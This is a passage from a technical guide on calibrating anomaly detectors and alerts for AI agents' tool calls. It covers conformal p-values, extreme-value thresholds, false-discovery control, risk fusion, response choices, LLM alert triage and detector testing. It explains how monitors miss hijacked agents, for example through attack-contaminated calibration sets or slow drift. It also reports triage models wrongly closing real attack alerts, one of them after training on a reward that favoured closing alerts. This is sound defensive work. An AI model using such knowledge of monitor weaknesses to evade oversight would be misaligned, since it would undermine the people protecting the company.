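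A separate threshold for the 40 invoice agents, which together make 200,000 calls in 25 days, would catch that export. For smaller groups, the team can subtract each agent's average surprisal before pooling the scores, but this doesn't correct for differences in their spread.

The calibration set also has to be free or nearly free of attacks. Two malicious calls among 200,000 hardly move the threshold. But if a hijacked agent made 2,000 exports on the day the team collected the set, those calls could take all the top places, and the next export would raise no alert. Counting at most five calls a day from each agent to a new tool, as suggested for baselines, would prevent this by leaving too few exports to reach the eleventh place.

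### Conformal p-values

*Conformal anomaly detection* turns each score into a *p-value*, which is roughly the share of harmless events that look at least as odd. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. The system raises an alert if p is no higher than the allowed false-positive rate. If the supplier export scores higher than all of 19,999 calibration calls, its p-value is 1/20,000, which is just low enough. With only 1,999 calibration calls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2,000, so no call could ever raise an alert.

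The added 1 counts the new event. If that event is harmless and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of ranking first is 1/(n + 1). This holds for any scoring method, so even a detector that assigned scores at random would meet its false-alarm budget, though it would catch almost no attacks.

This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the calibration and new events carries no information. Agents' calls often don't meet this assumption, because calls within a run resemble each other and this month's work may differ from last month's. Hennhöfer and colleagues also require the scoring rule to stay fixed while it scores both sets of events. A baseline that updates after every call violates this requirement. The company could score both sets with a frozen copy of the baseline, then replace the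 copy and recalibrate every night. If the baseline updates continuously instead, the p-values are only approximate.

Reweighting can correct some differences between the calibration data and current data. Suppose monthly reports make up 1% of calibration calls but 5% of calls at the end of the month. Giving each calibration report a weight of 5 and every other call a weight of 0.96 makes the calibration data match the end-of-month mix. This assumes that the share of reports has changed but normal reports still look the same. Reweighting also can't help with a new tool, because the calibration data contains no calls to that tool to reweight.

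The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets a company might have collected, and the company has just one. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that makes the p-values valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration events, the correction raises the lowest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. By the same formula, to use a threshold of one in 20,000, the company would need about 92,000 calibration calls instead of 20,000.

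### Estimating the tail from fewer events

An agent's first 2,000 calls can't show directly what happens once in 20,000 calls, but the pattern of its highest scores gives some indication. *Extreme value theory* describes how such patterns usually continue. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, compare the problem to choosing the height of the Dutch sea dikes after the flood of 1953, since a dike may have to withstand waves higher than any on record. Their method, SPOT, works as follows:

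1. It collects about 1,000 starting values and sets a preliminary threshold t at the level that 2% of them exceed.
2. It fits a curve called a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which those values exceed t. The curve has a scale σ and a shape γ, and a larger γ means that very extreme values are more common.
3. It calculates the alert threshold z for the allowed false-positive rate q.
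4. It flags each new value above z and leaves it out of the fit. A new value between t and z joins the fit, and the method recalculates z.

The formula for the threshold is

z = t + (σ/γ) · ((q·n/N)^(−γ) − 1)

where n is the number of values so far and N is the number above t. Suppose an agent has 2,000 results, and their sizes, on a logarithmic scale, are measured in standard deviations from the mean. Forty exceed t = 2.5, and the fitted scale is 0.5. For a rate of one in 20,000, a shape of 0.1 gives a threshold of 6.6 standard deviations.

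The threshold depends heavily on the shape parameter γ. With the same scale, a γ close to 0 gives a threshold of 5.5, and a γ of 0.3 gives 10.9. Forty values are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, because the typical error in γ is about 0.17. The supplier export in the earlier example, which scores 8.7 on a logarithmic scale, would raise an alert with either of the two lower thresholds but not with the highest.

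The method assumes that values are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change, and that the rarest harmless values continue the pattern of the moderately rare ones. The second assumption may be reasonable for ordinary result sizes, but not for a month-end report, which comes from a different task, or for a first-seen flag, which has no range of values to extend.

Siffer and colleagues also describe a version for changing data, which subtracts a moving average of recent normal values before applying the method. In a test on satellite measurements, its upper threshold stayed too high after the pattern changed, because the method kept every earlier peak. They suggest keeping only the latest peaks.

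In a test on network traffic, the basic method caught 86% of the attack traffic with a false-positive rate below 4%. The target rate was one in 10,000, but it applied to 50-millisecond windows of traffic and the results were for individual connections, so the test doesn't show whether the method met the target. A 4% rate on the company's runs would mean 200 false alerts a day.

### Dividing the budget among detectors

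A company usually runs several detectors on the same events. If five independent detectors each flag 1% of harmless runs, together they flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. *agentnorm* therefore divides one budget among all five, so a total of 1% leaves 0.2% for each. It predicts that a team would mute a monitor within a week if it was supposed to flag 1% of harmless runs but flagged 5%.

Dividing the false-alarm budget among detectors keeps the combined rate within budget even if the detectors aren't independent, because that rate can't exceed the sum of their individual rates. It can be much lower if several detectors flag the same runs. A team can use the leftover budget by lowering all the thresholds together until the number of calibration runs flagged by at least one detector reaches the limit. Alternatively, it can combine the scores and set a single threshold.

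Splitting the false-alert budget among several detectors makes the shortage of calibration data worse. If five detectors share 10 false alerts a day equally, each can raise two, or one per 100,000 calls, and needs at least 100,000 calibration calls. The company could also split the budget unequally, giving five alerts to a detector for payments and exports, where a missed attack is expensive, and dividing the other five among the remaining detectors. If it sets separate thresholds for different groups of agents, those also have to share the 10 alerts.

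### Limiting the share of alerts that are false

A budget limits the number of false alerts but not their share. The expected share is called the *false discovery rate*. The standard way to control it is the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which takes a batch of m p-values and a target α:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·α/m.
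3. Flag the k events with the lowest p-values.

Suppose the company applies this to its 5,000 runs every evening, with a target of 10%. If only one run stands out, its p-value must be at most 0.1/5,000, or one in 50,000. Getting a p-value that low takes at least 49,999 calibration runs, or about ten days of the fleet's work. If ten runs stand out, a p-value of one in 5,000 is low enough for each. The threshold is therefore looser during a large incident.

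Conformal p-values from the same calibration set aren't independent, because one unusually high calibration score raises the p-values of many new events. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers this case. Other procedures can fail, including Fisher's test, which combines a batch's p-values to decide whether the batch contains any anomaly. At its usual setting, Fisher's test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but Bates and colleagues calculated a rate of 20.5% for large batches three times the size of the calibration set.

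The company's budget of 10 false alerts a day corresponds to a false discovery rate (the share of alerts that are false) of 86%, even if the detector still catches 80% of attacks. A target of 10% is probably out of reach. With 1.6 real alerts a day, it would allow only 0.18 false alerts a day, or about one per 1.1 million calls.

The procedure also needs the whole batch, but an alert about a payment can't wait until evening. *Alpha-investing* handles events one at a time. It starts with a small allowance for error, uses part of it on each test and regains some with each alert. But a long series of harmless events uses up the allowance. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) explains that the threshold then approaches zero and the detector can make no more discoveries, which researchers call *alpha-death*.

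Suppose the allowance is 0.05 and the system allocates 1/(t(t + 1)) of it to run t, so the first run gets half and the second a sixth. These shares add up to 1 over an endless stream. With 49,999 calibration runs, no p-value can be lower than one in 50,000. The threshold falls below that at the 50th run, so if no alert has occurred by then, none ever will. Practical versions use the allowance more slowly, but Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, still consider alpha-investing difficult to use with conformal p-values because it detects so little.

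Rebjock and colleagues avoid alpha-death by giving old tests and old alerts less weight, so the threshold never falls below a fixed minimum. The guarantee then covers the share of alerts that are false, weighted towards recent ones, with a small constant added to the number of alerts to avoid division by zero. With a constant of 1, a target of 10% and a memory of about 5,000 runs, a fixed threshold of one in 50,000 satisfies their condition. This is as strict as the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for a single alert, but it can stay in place indefinitely.

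Krönert and colleagues instead apply a modified Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to a moving window of the latest p-values. They also give a rule for the size of the calibration set, because the wrong size can push the false discovery rate above its target. For a window of 5,000 runs, two malicious runs a day and a target of 10%, the smallest suitable set has 72,499 runs, or about 15 days of the fleet's work. Their theory assumes independent observations, and to use this version of the rule, the company would have to guess how common attacks are.

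A fixed budget works better for everyday monitoring, and the company can set it without knowing how common attacks are. Controlling the false discovery rate is more useful when analysts search a large batch for many related anomalies, for example after confirming that one agent has been hijacked.

### Checking a rate after every run

A team also needs to know whether the share of flagged runs is rising, since a rise may mean that an attack has reached many agents or that the calibration is out of date. Suppose the usual share is 1%, and after every run the team tests whether it has risen, using a standard test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That 5% applies to a single test on a fixed number of runs. Each further test gives a random cluster of flags another chance to look significant, so a team that never stops testing will eventually get a false alarm.

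*agentnorm* simulated 20,000 streams in which the true rate stayed at 1% and counted how many produced a false alarm within 10,000 runs.

| How the team checks the rate | Streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial test after every run | 34.9% |
| The same test, starting after 100 runs | 29.8% |
| Approximate test based on the normal distribution, starting after 30 runs | 44.2% |
| Exact binomial test once, at run 10,000 | 4.3% |
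| Confidence interval that is valid at all times | 1.1% |
| RateAlarm, the library's own test | 3.1% |

The company reaches 10,000 runs in two days, so repeated binomial tests would have about a one in three chance of raising a false alarm by then. When the developers calculated the probabilities exactly, they got nearly the same results, 34.4% for the repeated binomial test and 3.1% for RateAlarm.

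RateAlarm avoids the problem by treating the check as a series of fair bets. In a simple version, a balance starts at 1, doubles after each flagged run, and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 after each unflagged one. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.98/0.99, which is exactly 1, so the balance does not grow on average. *Ville's inequality* then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however often the team looks. If the true rate rises to 2%, the balance tends to grow and reaches 20 after roughly 770 runs. The actual test averages over many possible bets because nobody knows the new rate in advance.

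This slows detection. The table shows the median number of runs before the alarm goes off once the rate has doubled from 1% to 2%.

| Runs at the normal rate before the change | RateAlarm | Repeated binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 879 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 1,460 | 781 |
| 5,000 | 2,724 | 1,553 |

The delay grows because each normal run tends to lower the balance, which has to recover after the change. In the simple bet, the balance has typically fallen to about 0.04 after 1,000 normal runs. A delay of 2,724 runs takes about 13 hours for the whole fleet, nearly two weeks for the 40 invoice agents together, and about a year and a half for a single agent with five runs a day. The test therefore suits fleets and large groups, but its slowness makes it a poor substitute for alerts on individual calls.

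The same idea works with p-values instead of flags. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a balance that the system multiplies by ε·p^(ε−1) after each event, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the balance by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. One odd event changes little, but three in a row with p-values of 0.01 would take the balance from 1 to 125. If the system raises an alarm when the balance reaches 100, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that each p-value is valid whatever the earlier ones were. A fixed calibration set meets this condition only approximately. Their software also includes a version that regularly starts new bets, so that a long normal period delays detection of a later change less.

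Statisticians call such balances *e-values*, and *e-GAI* (2025) uses them for alpha-investing. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) adds feedback to tests on a continuing stream. At the company, the analysts' verdicts on earlier alerts would be the natural feedback.

An alarm from any of these tests, like a drift alarm, doesn't show whether the change is legitimate, so the team should check for an attack before collecting a new calibration set.

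## Turning novelty scores into alerts and responses

A threshold on the novelty score limits false alerts, but a detector that alerts on novelty alone may then miss most attacks. The score is more useful when combined with other signs of an attack and the harm the action could do.

### Baselines alone and in combination

Canale's November 2026 simulation of a 200-person company is the most direct test of this. The company had 343 devices and 166 machines, and produced 415,040 events a day in 35 kinds of log. Canale simulated 26 types of attack, including one in which an account logged in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later. Canale also added harmless work that resembles an attack, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups.

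Each detector processed the same events from ten simulated 36-hour periods and used the first 12 hours of each to learn. The last column of the table shows the share of attacks that analysts would find if they worked down from the highest-scoring alert and stopped at ten false alerts a day.

| Detector | Attacks found | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
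| Fixed attack patterns | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behavioural baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned context rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned rarity-weighted fusion | 63% | 11 | 63% |

The context rules are handwritten and check facts such as whether an engineer is on call. "Tuned" rules have exceptions for entities whose harmless work triggered them during the learning period. Fusion combines the signals from these rules with those from the baselines.

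The tuned rules alone found 52% of attacks, so adding the baselines and fusing the signals accounts for only 11 percentage points of the rise from 7% to 63%. The gain was larger when Canale fixed the thresholds on three simulations and tested them on the other seven, where fusion found 61% of attacks and the rules found 43%. However, fusion exceeded ten false positives a day in four of those seven simulations.

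Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, also found that rarity alone is a poor basis for alerts. They ranked the alerts in eight datasets, only one of which contained ordinary activity from a real company. Ranking by how rarely an alert type occurred gave an average AUC of at most 0.48, no better than chance. Ranking by how many different alert types occurred close together on the same machine gave 0.87. A weighted mix of five such measures, in which rarity received only about a tenth of the weight, gave 0.92. Rarity probably performed poorly partly because some attacks, such as web server scans, trigger the same rule hundreds of times, which makes their alerts common.

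This is indirect evidence about baselines, since Uetz and colleagues measured how rare each alert type was, rather than how rare an entity's actions were. The score of 0.92 also depends on seeing the alerts after each alert as well as those before it. The mix scored 0.75 with only the earlier alerts, which are all a system has when it must act immediately.

### How fusion combines signals

Canale's method keeps a risk between 0 and 1 for each entity and works as follows:

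1. A detector gives each signal a score s between 0 and 1.
2. The system discounts the score by f, the number of times a day that the rule behind it fires:

   w = s / (1 + f/10)

3. It adds the weighted signal to the entity's risk r:

   r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

4. The risk halves every six hours.
5. The system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that at least two different signals contributed or one has a weight of at least 0.5. It then raises no more alerts about that entity for six hours.

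The formula in step 3 is called a *noisy-OR*. It treats each weight as the chance that the signal comes from a real attack. If the signals are independent, the chance that none of them comes from a real attack is the product of the (1 − w) terms, and the risk is 1 minus that product.

The discount in step 2 is called *rarity weighting*. A score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.03 if the rule fires 300 times a day. At the invented company, agents use a tool for the first time 50 times a day, so a first-use signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.13. A narrower rule could fire only when none of the agent's peers uses the tool either. If that rule fired once a day, the supplier export would have a weight of 0.73 and raise an alert by itself.

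Weaker signals trigger an alert only when their combined risk is high enough. Suppose a hijacked invoice agent uses a new tool that some of its peers also use, fetches an unusually large result and makes several calls that the system refuses. All three signals score 0.8, but their rules fire 50, 5 and 10 times a day, so their weights are 0.13, 0.53 and 0.40. The first two signals bring the risk to 0.60, and the third raises it to 0.76, which is enough for an alert. If the refused calls come six hours later, the risk has already fallen to 0.30, and they raise it only to 0.58, which is too low for an alert.

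The strength of the discount mattered more than the choice of formula. When Canale added up the signals' scores, analysts would have found 2% of attacks within ten false positives a day. They would have found 10% using a noisy-OR with a milder discount, w = s/(1 + log(1 + f)), and 49% using the version described above. A model trained on labelled attacks did better, with 59% against 45% for that version on the same simulations, but few companies have enough labelled attacks on their agents to train one.

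Risk has its own half-life, which is much shorter than the baseline's. Lengthening it from one hour to 24 hours raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day, because harmless signals accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. Canale therefore recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

Noisy-OR can also count the same evidence twice. A single use of a new tool may trigger both the first-use rule and the rule for unusual sequences. In the version with the milder discount, requiring separate detectors, rather than separate rules, to agree cut false positives from 290 to 78 a day and lowered the share of attacks found from 62% to 58%.

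New agents present the opposite problem, because a detector that is switched off during the cold start adds nothing to the fused risk, just like one that has found nothing wrong. If the result-size check were unavailable in the example above, the other two signals would give a risk of 0.48 instead of 0.76. A low fused risk is therefore less reassuring for a new agent than for an established one.

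### Spreading risk to linked entities

An attack may leave a little evidence on each of several entities, so in another version of the method, Canale linked entities that appear in the same events, such as a person and a laptop, or a service and the data it reads. A signal about one entity also adds 40% of its weight to the risk of each linked entity. Only entities with a signal of their own can raise an alert.

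Suppose an invoice agent starts an unusual number of helpers, one helper reads an unfamiliar table, and somebody signs in to the clerk's account from a new device. The weights are 0.5 for the agent and 0.6 each for the helper and the clerk, so none of the three reaches 0.7 alone. If the agent is linked to both of the others, it receives 0.24 from each, and its risk becomes

1 − (0.5 × 0.76 × 0.76) = 0.71

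The agent now raises an alert, while the helper and the clerk stay just below the threshold at 0.68.

Canale measured the gain from links by running the same tuned signals with and without them, again within ten false positives a day. Links raised detection from 62% to 81% for the 121 attacks that crossed several parts of the system, such as office accounts and production machines. Detection rose only from 63% to 66% for the 238 attacks confined to one part. Links are therefore most useful for agents that start helpers or work through several accounts.

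Spreading risk also produces more alerts. Without the ten-a-day limit, false positives rose from 11 to 19 a day. Entities with many links are the main source of noise, so Canale stopped those with more than 150 links from passing on risk. At the invented company, the service account shared by 100 finance agents would fall under that limit, so one signal about it would raise the risk of all 100. A limit of 50 would prevent this. In a test with untuned signals, the limit of 50 reduced false positives from 633 to 368 a day but lowered the share of attacks found from 76% to 70%.

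### Where these results may not hold

The simulated company had unusually good logs. Every system recorded its activity, and complete tables linked devices and accounts to their owners. The company also suffered about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. The entities were people, devices and services, not AI agents.

Tuning helped mainly with familiar attacks. Tuned fusion found 90% of the attack types that existed when Canale wrote the rules, but only 22% of the types added later.

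Detection also fell as the company grew. In a version that sent severe signals straight to analysts, detection within ten false positives a day dropped from 62% to 32% when the number of people and the traffic both increased tenfold, because there was ten times as much harmless activity but the same limit on false positives. The rarity weighting may contribute, because a rule that fires five times a day in a small company may fire 50 times in a large one, which lowers the weight of a score of 0.8 from 0.53 to 0.13. Measuring f per thousand agents might help, but Canale did not test this.

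Fusion raised about three alerts a day on the real login records from Los Alamos but found none of the 169 intrusions. Adding a signal from a neural network produced one correct alert, which covered 19 of the intrusions. The records came from one kind of log, so fusion had almost nothing to combine with the novelty signals.

Results on a separate synthetic insider-threat dataset were mixed. Two forms of fusion found 46% and 47% of the insiders, with 1.5 and 5.4 false positives a day respectively. The baselines found 89%, but with 291 false positives a day. When Canale ranked the baselines' alerts and stopped at ten false positives a day, the baselines still found 53% of the insiders, more than either form of fusion. The argument for combining signals is therefore strongest when a company has several kinds of evidence that can confirm each other.

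### Choosing a response

Alerting an analyst is only one possible response to an unusual call. Cheaper responses need less evidence.

| Response | What happens | What justifies it | Cost if the call is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The system logs the score and updates the agent's risk | Any call | Almost none |
| Enrich | It gathers the agent's history, its peers' history and recent releases | High novelty | A little computing time |
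| Ask for approval | The call waits for the principal to confirm it | High novelty and an action that is hard to undo | About a minute of the principal's time |
| Hold | The run waits for an analyst | High fused risk, or high novelty with severe possible harm | Perhaps half an hour's delay |
| Suspend | The system revokes the agent's credentials | Several independent signs of attack, or a confirmed compromise | The agent's work stops |

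High novelty alone justifies only the first two responses. Going further depends on the possible harm as well. If p is the probability that the call is malicious, H is the damage the response would prevent and C is the cost of applying it to a harmless call, the response is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a stolen supplier table would cost the company $200,000 and asking the clerk costs $10. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the export is malicious is above about 1 in 20,000. Suspending the agent for a day costs $2,000, so suspension is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 1%. A research agent's first visit to a website might be just as novel, but if it could cost at most $100, asking for approval is worthwhile only if the chance that the visit is malicious is above 9%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) likewise treats triage as a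 cost-sensitive decision, because missed attacks and unnecessary investigations have different costs.

The hard part is estimating p, because neither a novelty score nor the fused risk is a probability of attack. Canale tested the fused scores as predictions of whether an alert was real. Their average squared error was 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every alert a probability of 50%. The company can instead estimate p from the share of past alerts with similar scores that were real. If it has too few, it can roughly rank possible harm. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that many products already do this by combining anomaly scores with the importance of the system, the account's privileges and known threats.

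Asking the clerk for approval can settle whether anyone asked for the export, which a novelty score cannot show. The request should show the table, the number of rows and the destination as the system recorded them, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary. If the clerk's own account may be compromised, an analyst should decide instead.

Suspending an agent has to include revoking its credentials. AWS warns that otherwise someone can restart it with the same access. It recommends first saving the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations, then blocking its permissions, and finally notifying other workflows so that they can switch to a safe fallback. More than one person should have to approve the agent's return, and the company should rehearse the procedure every quarter.

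That order could be too slow for the invoice agent, which makes a call about every three seconds. If saving its state takes a minute, it can make another 20 calls before it loses access. Holding its calls during the save would prevent this and still preserve the evidence.

Automatic suspension also makes mistakes. Canale compared human review of every alert with a system that isolated entities whenever a language model was at least 80% confident of an attack. The automatic system contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, while human reviewers contained 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. The automatic system needed six reviews a day instead of 76, but two of its 16 daily actions interrupted harmless work. Automatic suspension is easiest to justify when the evidence is strong and the interruption would do little damage.

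### What an alert should show

The person who receives an alert needs to know what was unusual, compared with what, and why it could matter. For the supplier export, the alert might contain the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Call | Export of the supplier table, 18,000 rows, to a file outside the accounting system |
| Agent's history | No exports in 12,000 calls |
| Peers' history | No exports by the other 39 invoice agents |
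| Rest of the company | 30 agents make 60 exports a day |
| Signals | Tool that no peer uses (0.73), large result (0.53), combined risk 0.87 |
| Possible harm | The table contains suppliers' bank details |
| Context | The clerk's request, the invoice being processed and any recent release |
| Unavailable checks | Time of day |
| Response so far | Call on hold, credentials still active |

The three comparisons follow Microsoft Sentinel, which compares an action with the user's own history, the user's peers and the whole organisation. An analyst can check "No exports by the other 39 invoice agents" more easily than a surprisal of 19.6 bits. Uetz and colleagues recommend showing each component of a combined score so that analysts can see what raised it.

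A novelty score's label should describe what it measures. Sentinel gives each activity an "investigation priority score" from 0 to 10, which suggests urgency although it measures how abnormal the activity is. To decide what to open first, an analyst also needs Microsoft's separate estimate of an asset's "blast radius", the damage that could follow if someone compromised it.

An alert rarely contains the whole attack. In Canale's simulation, the fused alerts that detected an attack contained 46% of its events on average, compared with 39% for the baselines' alerts. Each alert should therefore link to the complete run and to the runs of any helpers.

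Related alerts should also be grouped. When risk spread along links, each detected attack produced alerts on an average of 4.3 entities, compared with 2.2 without links. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes grouping related alerts so that an analyst can work on a whole group. For agents, the run identifier and the record of who started each helper are a natural basis for these groups.

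### Learning from dismissals

When an analyst dismisses an alert, they should record why, because the follow-up depends on the reason. If the auditors will request the export every quarter, the team can add the held events to the baseline and create an exception. If the export was a one-off, the analyst can close the alert and leave the rule unchanged. If the log named the wrong agent, the team should correct the log. If the analyst couldn't tell what happened, the team should keep the events out of the baseline.

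Exceptions reduce false alarms but also hide some attacks. In Canale's simulation, they cut the context rules' false positives from 4,310 to 62 a day and lowered the share of attacks found from 69% to 60%. Narrow exceptions hide fewer attacks. The exception for the auditors' export could cover only this agent, this table and this destination until the end of the audit. An exception for all exports by finance agents would also cover the thief's export.

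The team can use past verdicts to estimate what fraction of each rule's alerts are real. A new rule's 21st alert could be real even if the first 20 were false, so the estimate shouldn't be zero. The formula that blended an agent's history with its peers' can also blend a rule's record with the average across all rules. Suppose one alert in seven is real across all rules, and the team gives that average the weight of seven alerts. The estimate for the new rule is then (0 + 1)/(20 + 7), or about 4%.

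The system should count an alert as harmless only if an analyst dismissed it. A study cited in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* found that security teams ignored 62% of all alerts, and if the system counted those as harmless, it would learn from decisions that nobody made. Analysts also give no verdicts on calls that never raised an alert, so the team should review a few random lower-scoring calls each day.

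Some systems learn from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT, which automatically closes harmless alerts and escalates critical ones. Such a system can save a lot of work, but if analysts have repeatedly dismissed one kind of attack by mistake, it may learn to dismiss that kind too.

### Letting a language model close alerts

A language model can read an alert and its context and decide whether a person needs to see it. Canale tested this on a two-day simulation in which fusion had detected 39 of 73 attacks. An attack counted as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

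| Who can close alerts | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with tools to investigate | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |

When both models could close alerts freely, they removed about 90% of the false positives but also lost 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The limits allowed flash-lite to close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the fused risk was below 0.9, which saved about a third of the attacks it would otherwise have lost.

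A complete system with stronger upstream detection did much better. It used tuned signals and spread risk between linked entities. It also sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, so only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on Gemini 4's verdict. The model cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of those 25 attacks. It closed many alerts about real attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert open on a linked entity. On three new simulations, it lost four attacks.

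Training a model to triage alerts can make it worse at the task. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alert, −1 for closing a real one and 0.5 for sending a real one to review. If an alert has probability p of being real, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to review. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below 40%, which is a very high risk of missing an attack. After this training, the model wrongly closed 57% to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack in the first three runs, up from 36%. The reward may be the cause, but raising the penalty for closing a real alert to 5 gave mixed results.

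Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied how models make such mistakes. They gave five kinds of language-model agent 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and let the agents search the surrounding logs. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They often mistook one empty search for evidence that nothing was wrong. Asking an agent to review its own decision usually made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

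Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. But the test was easier than it sounds, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and missed only 2.2% of attack alerts.

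Other results are more favourable to language models. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. In one test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 34 of 35 alerts correctly, but the one it got wrong was one of only five attacks. With so few attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 28% to over 99%.

How well a model triages alerts also depends on the evidence it receives. *CT0* (2026) reports a test in which a model saw only the alerts' signatures and rough counts and had to choose a quarter of the alert groups for review. It kept 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks. Ranking by the number of alerts kept 42.4%, and a random choice would have kept about 25%.

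*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study based on interviews with 25 security practitioners, found that as they delegated more to language models, their main worry shifted from false alarms to missing attacks by relying too heavily on the models.

Suppose the invented company's analysts receive ten false alerts and 1.6 real ones a day, and a model closes them at the same rates as Gemini 4 did in the first test. It would close about nine false alerts a day and one real alert every two days. If people rechecked two randomly chosen closed alerts a day, they would find a wrongly closed attack about once every ten days.

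## Testing whether the detector works

A team can count a detector's alerts from its first day, but it can't count the attacks that raised none. To estimate how many the detector would miss, the team needs anomalies that it created itself and a test that resembles everyday work. A reasonable test has five steps:

1. Replay past events in the order they happened.
2. Run the detector silently beside live work and count its alerts.
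3. Plant known anomalies of several sizes in harmless runs.
4. Repeat the replay and the planting with whole agents and tools removed from the history.
5. Report the results at a realistic prevalence, and separately for new and established agents.

### Replaying past events

Suppose the invented company has 60 days of logs. It could fit the baseline on the first 30 days, set the thresholds on the next ten and replay the last 20 with the thresholds fixed. The replay covers 100,000 runs and, at the budgeted ten false alerts a day, should produce about 200 false alerts. During the replay, the system should update with the same delays and caps as in live use, and use only what the company knew at the time. If the team corrected an agent's peer group on day 55, the replay should use the wrong group until then.

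Testing on a random sample of runs is easier, but the detector is then fitted partly on runs that happened after the ones it is tested on. If an agent starts to use the currency tool on day 50, the fitting data will include some of its later calls, so the tool will not be new to the detector when it is tested on the first call.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* measured a similar leak using AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. One detector used only tool names, a hash of each call's arguments and the length of each response. Its AUC was 0.898 when the fitting and test data shared tasks, but 0.640 when they didn't. It had apparently learned which tools went with which task. Abbasi and colleagues found no measurable loss on unseen tasks, probably because all the tasks in each area of their data shared one set of tools. A team can't easily predict which result it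 would get, so it should use different tasks for fitting and testing.

A replay also can't show what happens after the system holds a call, because the log records what the agent did when nothing stopped it. If the system had blocked the supplier export, the agent might have given up or read the table one row at a time.

### Running silently beside live work

In a silent run, the detector scores live calls and writes its alerts to a file without interrupting anyone. This can reveal problems that don't show up when replaying tidy, complete logs, such as entries that arrive late or lack a principal.

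One day is too short for a silent run to give a good estimate of the false alert rate. If the detector raises ten false alerts that day, its true average could be from 5 to 18 a day. If it raises 100 in ten days, the average is probably between 8 and 12 a day. Someone has to read the alerts from the run, because a few may be real attacks. A silent run is a poor test of whether the detector catches attacks, since it may contain none, or only ones that nobody knows about.

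### Planting known anomalies

The team can measure detection by changing one thing in a harmless run and checking whether the detector flags the result. The synthetic test of *agentnorm* used this method on runs by three agents working for three customers. The table compares the results, with false alarms limited to 1% of runs.

| Planted anomaly | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| A tool never seen before | 100% |
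| Data belonging to another customer | 100% |
| The same call ten times in a row | 100% |
| Three extra copies of ordinary calls | 98.7% |
| One result 100 times its usual size | 69.3% |
| One result 30 times its usual size | 26.1% |
| One result ten times its usual size | 4.8% |

The last three rows are the most informative because they show where detection begins to fail. Planting only the hundredfold result would make it seem that the library catches most oversized results, and planting only the tenfold result would make it seem that it catches almost none. The first row shows that 0.7% of the runs raised an alert before anyone changed them, so the tenfold result accounts for only about four of the 4.8 percentage points.

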